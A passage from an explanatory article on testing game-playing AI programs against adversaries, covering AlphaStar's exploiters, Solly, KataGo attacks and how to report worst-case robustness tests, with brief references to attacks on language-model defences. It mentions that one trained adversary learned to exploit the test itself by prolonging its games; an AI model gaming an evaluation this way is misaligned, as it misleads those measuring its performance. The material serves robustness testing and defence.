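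To check their methods, Berner and colleagues trained a second program from scratch with about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five's minimum win rate is therefore below 2% if the permitted opponents include a program trained with that much computation. The second program learned by ordinary self-play and had never trained against OpenAI Five. It was probably just better at Dota 2, so its wins are not evidence of a specific weakness like KataGo's.

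### Exploiters in AlphaStar's training

DeepMind took the opposite approach with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, by including adversaries in its training. DeepMind (*AlphaStar*, 2019) compares these adversaries to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the training "league" and its three kinds of agent.

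| Agent | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current and past members of the league, especially those that beat it, and itself | To beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Only the current main agents | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | Past members of the league, especially those that beat it | To find weaknesses shared by the whole league |

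All the agents began as copies of a network that imitated human players. The exploiters returned to this starting point from time to time so they would look for new weaknesses instead of refining attacks on old ones. Whenever an exploiter found a winning strategy, the main agents met it in later games and could learn to counter it, a mechanism that self-play lacks.

The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players. AlphaStar then played on the public server under anonymous accounts and ranked above 99.8% of human players with each of the game's three races.

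Some evidence suggests that the exploiters made AlphaStar more robust. The main exploiters trained against the main agents throughout but did worse over time, and the main agents improved against a separate group of opponents that followed particular human strategies. In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues also found that simple self-play produced a program with a high Elo rating that was more likely to lose to some past version of itself, a weakness that a tester could not have seen from the rating alone.

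None of this measures the final agent's worst case, because an exploiter in the league has limited time before its next reset and its target changes while it learns. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes an attempt to reproduce the league with less computation, infers that AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with the main agents within a single training period. If so, a new exploiter could still become a serious opponent quickly, at least for part of the 44 days. A direct test would freeze the final agent and train a fresh adversary against it until the adversary stopped improving.

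The public games could not replace such a test. Opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so they could not prepare for it or try the same trick again. Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to get a stable rating, and state that the games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

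### Failing situations in simulated football

Training a full adversary takes a lot of computation, so some researchers instead search for situations that a program handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this by applying a method called MADRID to TiZero, a program that plays a football video game. Each situation is a starting arrangement of the game, including where the ball is.

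MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and, for each of several reference programs, archives up to one situation per cell. It repeatedly takes a situation from the archive, changes it slightly, and estimates TiZero's regret, which is roughly how much better the reference program would have done from the same start. If the regret is higher than that of the situation stored for that cell, the new situation replaces it. This produces a map of TiZero's failures across the pitch, including one that involves the offside rule. An adversary trained only to win would tend to settle on one way of winning and might never reveal the other failures.

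An opponent who starts from kick-off may be unable to create these situations, just as a Go opponent may be unable to reach the positions that Lan and colleagues constructed. The regret estimates are therefore not a lower bound on TiZero's exploitability in a full match.

### Solly and Liar's Poker

Solly, a program for Liar's Poker, did much better in a worst-case test than KataGo or the older poker programs. Each player holds a few private digits, and players take turns bidding on how often a digit occurs across all hands. If all the other players challenge a bid, the bidder wins one unit from each of them if the bid is correct and pays each of them one unit if it is wrong. Dewey and colleagues trained Solly by self-play with an algorithm designed to approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player games. They used small versions of the game, mostly with three digits per player, each from 1 to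 3.

The program was tested against people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street, against language models, and against an adversary trained to beat it. The table gives the results for the two-player game in which each player has three digits.

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's average gain per hand, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | +0.19 ± 0.03 |
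| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | +0.09 ± 0.03 |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −0.04 ± 0.10 |
| Trained adversary | 1,000 | 44% | −0.12 ± 0.03 |

The adversary narrowly beats Solly. Its advantage over the human players is within the margin of error. If neither seat has an advantage, the result implies an exploitability of at least about 0.12, compared with at least 0.946 for KataGo at 4,096 visits. Part of this difference comes from the luck of the deal, which limits how often any opponent can win at Liar's Poker, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

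In the three-player version, Dewey and colleagues measured how the worst case changed during training. They saved Solly at different stages and trained new adversaries against two identical copies of each saved version. An adversary won about 1.0 units per hand against an early version, but only about 0.25 against later ones. The maximum is 2, for a player who wins every hand with a successful bid. In this game, longer self-play reduced the exploitability that an attacker could find, as many people had expected it to in Go.

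Dewey and colleagues point out that their adversaries give only a lower bound on how exploitable Solly is. Each adversary trained for a million steps, whereas Solly had played billions of hands. Networks with layers four times as large won no more, which makes it less likely that the original networks were simply too small. But in Go, the cyclic adversary began to beat versions of KataGo that used more search only late in its training. The short training runs against Solly don't rule out a similar late success, although such a small game leaves less room for an undiscovered strategy. With three players, even an equilibrium strategy also doesn't guarantee a player any particular result if the other two deviate from the equilibrium.

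### Chess, poker and the role of measurement

The most direct comparison between Go and another game used the same kind of attacker against chess and Go versions of AlphaZero. The first version of *Approximate Exploitability*, from 2020, reports that the attacker could beat a chess program that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not one that had trained for 100,000 or more. In Go, the attacker found a highly effective exploit no matter how much the program searched. This exploit may have resembled the pass attack, because it took advantage of how AlphaZero's network handled scoring at the end of the game, a step that chess does not have.

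This is weak evidence that Go offers attackers more opportunities. The chess program was far from the best, since it could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. The attacker was also less effective in chess generally, even against an opponent playing random moves, so it may have failed against the chess program more because the attack was poor than because the program was robust.

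The robots and the no-limit poker programs show that Go programs are not the only ones with such a gap. Whether developers could measure the worst case while improving a program may predict the gap better than the game itself does. In limit hold'em, where the size of each bet is fixed, researchers have been able to calculate exploitability since 2011. Lisý and Bowling credit this with much of the progress that followed, and by 2015 a program called Cepheus had essentially solved the game. Developers of the no-limit hold'em programs that did worse than folding also aimed for an equilibrium, but they could compute one only for a simplified game and had to judge the real programs by tournaments.

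Limit hold'em is also a far smaller game, so measurement alone may not explain the difference. Go is like no-limit hold'em in that it is too large for exact calculation and developers judged their programs by match results. Unlike the poker programs, however, self-play in Go does not explicitly aim for an equilibrium.

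## What a worst-case test should report

Developers of Go programs cannot calculate exploitability exactly, but they can search for adversarial opponents and report the results alongside the usual ratings. The most detailed advice comes from research on image classifiers, where researchers kept publishing defences against altered images and others soon broke them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist for avoiding mistakes that make weak defences look strong, but warn against following it mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. Much of their advice applies to Go, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 add to it.

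### Fix the program, the rules and the attacker's access

The report should start with the exact network, its visits and search threads per move, and its settings for passing and resigning. Readers need these details to interpret or repeat the result. The success of the pass attack, for instance, depends on the amount of search and the scoring rules, so the report should state the rules too.

Carlini and colleagues also ask for a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Writing it down beforehand stops the developer from dismissing a loss as unfair and the attacker from claiming a win that used capabilities it ruled out. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial problems have become harder to define and evaluate since researchers turned to language models.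 Go avoids much of this because the attacker has to make legal moves and every game has a winner.

A report should state what the attacker knew and how often it could play or query the program. Researchers often call an attacker "adaptive", but *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that the word has two meanings. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, while an "iterative-adaptive" one improves by repeatedly trying its attack on the target. Victim-play needs only repeated trials, so an adversary can learn to beat a retrained KataGo without knowing how the developers retrained it.

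The tester should also state how much computation was used to choose the attacker's moves and to train it, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from. Otherwise readers will underestimate how much computation the attack took.

### Train several attackers and check that they can win

An attacker can fail for reasons unrelated to the program's strength. In the first version of *Approximate Exploitability*, the attacker beat an early chess program but not later ones. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against the later programs and so had nothing to learn from. They repeated the attack on their chess program in three separate runs and got similar results. This shows that the result was not a fluke, but all three runs may share the same flaw.

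Starting adversaries from different points helps more. The gift attack came from an early adversary that did not yet use rings, while adversaries that started from a fully trained ring attacker kept attacking rings. Carlini and colleagues also recommend using different kinds of attack, since near-copies add little. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies this idea to models that generate moves in a board game. One attacker picks the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. A second picks the move that most distorts the board position decoded from the network's activations, and a third steers the game towards unusual sequences. An opponent that moves at random provides a baseline.

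Training several adversaries also reduces the risk that a test fails because training got stuck on a weak strategy. This probably happened to three of the nine adversaries in the iterated training of Tseng and colleagues, which did poorly. If one run in three got stuck, a test with a single adversary would mislead the tester a third of the time, while three independent runs would all get stuck in only one test in 27. Real runs share code and settings, so the risk that all three get stuck is higher than that.

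Before reporting that an attack failed, the tester should show that the method can beat at least one system. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on a system that others have already broken, or on one built with a deliberate flaw. For Go, the 2022 KataGo network is a convenient target. If a method can't beat that network on a budget that was enough for the cyclic adversary, its failure against a newer network is weak evidence that the newer network is robust.

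The tester also has to check that the adversary has trained for long enough. Carlini and colleagues propose doubling the attacker's effort to see whether the attacker succeeds more often. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), for example, an adversary learns which of a player's options to remove in small poker games. In one experiment, the player's average result fell from −0.5 after five rounds of the adversary's training to −1.9 after 25. This check can fail, because an attacker can make no progress for a long time and then improve quickly, as the cyclic adversary did against KataGo with more search.

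A worst-case test should use human attackers as well as automated ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on defences for language models. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. In Go, a trained program found the cyclic attack first, and people then copied it.

### Plot the win rate against the attacker's cost

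A win rate at a single budget can rank programs wrongly. Here are invented results for two programs that use the same amount of search.

| Attacker's training, V100 days | Win rate against program A | Win rate against program B |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2% | 15% |
| 500 | 5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 30% |

A tester who stopped at 500 days would choose A, but an attacker with 2,000 days would beat A almost every time. For this reason, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) recommends reporting the whole curve. It considers a defence strong if a large increase in the attacker's budget raises the success rate only slightly.

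*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how to report such measurements precisely, although it measures the defender's computation instead of the attacker's. It sets a target in advance, such as reducing an attack's success rate to 10%, and measures how much computation the defence needs to reach it. For each run it gives the last checkpoint that missed the target and the first that met it, because the crossing point lies between them. On its main task, spam recognition, the computation needed grew as the 0.60 power of the model's size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much. A Go tester could similarly report how much training an attacker needs to win half its games. Choosing the target beforehand prevents anyone from picking whichever threshold makes the program look best.

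A report should plot the win rate at different numbers of victim visits alongside the training curve. The plot should include settings with little search, where a remaining weakness is easier to see. The May 2023 network won all 50 of its games against the original cyclic adversary at 32 visits, but Wang and colleagues found that it lost 119 of 2,050 games (5.8%) with less search, so the defence had made the mistake rarer but had not removed it.

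If the tester picks the best of many checkpoints, its win rate should be measured again on new games. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50% and each plays 50 games. The highest score among them will be about 63% on average. Wang and colleagues played 50 games per checkpoint for their training graph, but about 1,000 to get the main results for the checkpoint they selected.

The report should also give the defended program's strength in ordinary Go, because a user may reasonably accept a small loss of strength but not a large one. KataGo with the rule against passing won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. That is a loss of about 30 Elo points, compared with about 115 for v9, the network from the nine rounds of attack and defence.

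### Check how the attacker wins, then defend and repeat

The tester should confirm that the attacker loses to an opponent the victim beats easily, to rule out that the attacker wins because it is the stronger player. They should also read the games, because an attacker can learn to exploit the test itself, as the gift adversary did by prolonging its games.

Each change to the program requires retraining the attackers and repeating the test. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attacks used in training, because the defence may have adapted to those alone. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) accepts older attacks as a useful baseline but says they miss what a resourceful attacker would do next. Old attacks are still worth running, because a loss to one is informative and the test takes very little computation.

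Finally, the tester should publish the games, the code and the networks. Carlini and colleagues mention researchers who spent five times as long rebuilding a group of published defences as testing them. The games also let Go players judge what went wrong, as they did in the dispute over the pass attack. Because the games can also help attackers, it makes sense to give them to the program's developer first.

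### What no wins in 50 games shows

Suppose an attacker wins none of *n* independent games. If its true win rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual two-sided 95% interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.025:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.025^{1/n}.$$

| Games without a win | Upper limit on this attacker's win rate |
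|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 200 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% |

The limit applies to one attacker against one network at one setting. It also assumes that the games vary. If both programs always choose the same move in the same position, 50 games with the same colours will be identical and provide no more evidence than one.

More games reduce the uncertainty about this attacker but provide no information about others. Let *W*<sub>1</sub>, …, *W<sub>k</sub>* be the true win rates of the attackers that the tester tried, and *W*\* the highest win rate of any permitted attacker. The test may miss a weakness of size

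$$W^*-\max(W_1,\ldots,W_k),$$

and the number of games does not appear in this expression. If the original adversary had lost 5,000 games to the May 2023 network instead of 50, the upper limit on its win rate would have fallen from 7.1% to 0.07%. The retrained adversary would still have won 47% at 4,096 visits.

Trying another attacker can raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so a wider search may narrow the gap but can't widen it. The gap closes if one of the attackers is a best response, but the tester couldn't tell this from the results.

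A few failed training runs show little about whether a method works. By the same formula, if three independent runs all fail, the method could still succeed in up to 71% of runs. After ten failures, the limit is 31%. Both figures apply only to that method on that budget, and a better method might succeed every time.

Searching for failures deliberately is much better than waiting for them to turn up. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an adversary might find it directly.

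Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers cannot prove a defence robust; they can only try hard to break it and fail. A careful tester would therefore write something like "None of four attackers, each trained for 2,000 V100 days, won more than 2% of games at 4,096 visits" rather than call the program robust.

### Objections to testing the worst case

Most people who play Go never try anything like the cyclic attack, and for years KataGo's users came to no harm by not knowing about it. Practitioners in other fields have also doubted that such attacks matter in practice. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about attacks on machine learning, but some found them "futuristic". It attributes this partly to the unconvincing attackers that researchers usually assume.

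This is a good argument for using average results as long as the opponents stay the same, but they may change once someone publishes an exploit. Worst-case tests can also be useful when nobody intends to attack, since they reveal mistakes that could happen by accident. For example, KataGo may misjudge a large ring of stones even if neither player planned to form one.

Gray-box access lets an adversary run the program's network on millions of positions. An opponent on a Go server sees only the program's moves, so a test that allows gray-box access could exaggerate the danger. The cyclic adversary won far less often against Leela Zero and ELF, which it had never trained against, than against KataGo.

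For KataGo the assumption is realistic, because anyone can download the program. Keeping a network private offers limited protection because, as Wang and colleagues warn, an attacker can train against a public program and try the same strategy on a private one. Carlini and colleagues say that a defence may depend on a secret only if its owner can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A cryptographic key can meet these conditions, but a network that took years to train is hard to replace. The tester can report one win rate for attackers with gray-box access and another for attackers trained only on other programs. If a program resists attackers with gray-box access, the less informed ones should do no better, but a program that resists the less informed attackers may still be vulnerable to those with gray-box access.

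A more basic objection is that every existing Go program loses to some opponent, so a test that reports only whether such an opponent exists won't help anyone choose between programs.

Unlimited computation would make every Go program fail, so a worst-case test has to report the attacker's budget as part of its result. Nasr and colleagues take a stricter view for language models and give the attacker ample computation, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They also argue that a defence is not secure in any strong sense if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors, and this applies to Go too. A developer can say that one program is harder to exploit than another without calling either safe. The test should also report the kind of failure, because losing to an opponent that amateurs can beat is a worse sign than losing to a program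 that plays better Go.

The hardest objection to answer is that worst-case tests need too much computation. Training the cyclic adversary would have taken about six years on one V100. The attacker in the first version of *Approximate Exploitability* used 68 specialised chips for a day in its larger games. Even in Leduc poker, training it took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation takes 30 microseconds. A small team doesn't have the computing power for a thorough test in Go, and a poor test that finds nothing might mislead readers more than no test would.

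A test that finds nothing is informative only if the search was large, but if an attack that takes little effort wins, the tester has found a weakness and can stop. It makes sense to begin with published adversaries, positions that earlier programs misjudged, and a strong player who knows the existing tricks. An automated search for difficult positions could come next. Samvelyan presents MADRID, the method tried on simulated football, as a fast alternative that needs no training, although it does not produce an opponent.

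Training a new adversary can come last, and it may give a useful result well before it finishes. The cyclic adversary was winning most of its games at 4,096 visits after a third of its training. A developer who has paid to train a program like KataGo can probably afford that much. Anyone who can't afford it should say which tests are missing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this for a group of language-model defences. It uses only attackers that know the defence they face, and it identifies the one defence for which an adaptive attack was too expensive.

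### Choosing a measurement for each use

Someone who uses KataGo for analysis mainly needs its evaluations to be right in the positions that people reach. The best measurement is its average accuracy over such positions, supplemented by a set of known problem positions. Comparing different amounts of search is useful but not sufficient. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure the tension in a position and finds that the results change little between 20 and 200 visits. This is good evidence that the measure does not depend much on search in that range, but it cannot rule out a blind spot in the network, because all the settings use the same network.

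An ordinary rating is the right measure for a Go program used as a sparring partner. The player wants a game at a suitable level, and an exploit spoils only the games of people who choose to use it.

A prize match needs a worst-case test limited to strategies that a person can learn and carry out without a computer. The opponent knows which program they will face and may prepare for months, as Shin Jin-seo did. The organisers could give several strong players the exact network and settings, a list of known attacks and time to practise. If the network will stay secret until the match, the players should practise on similar public networks. An exploit that depends on a computer search at every move is less relevant, but it may contain an idea that a person can use.

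When a program is open to attackers, as on a server where anyone can play for money, its average rating is a poor guide to the risk. Attackers can try many strategies, keep the one that works and share it. The developer needs a curve of win rate plotted against the attacker's budget for the exact version in use, and a new curve after every update. They can then compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker would gain, taking into account that a published attack costs far less to copy.
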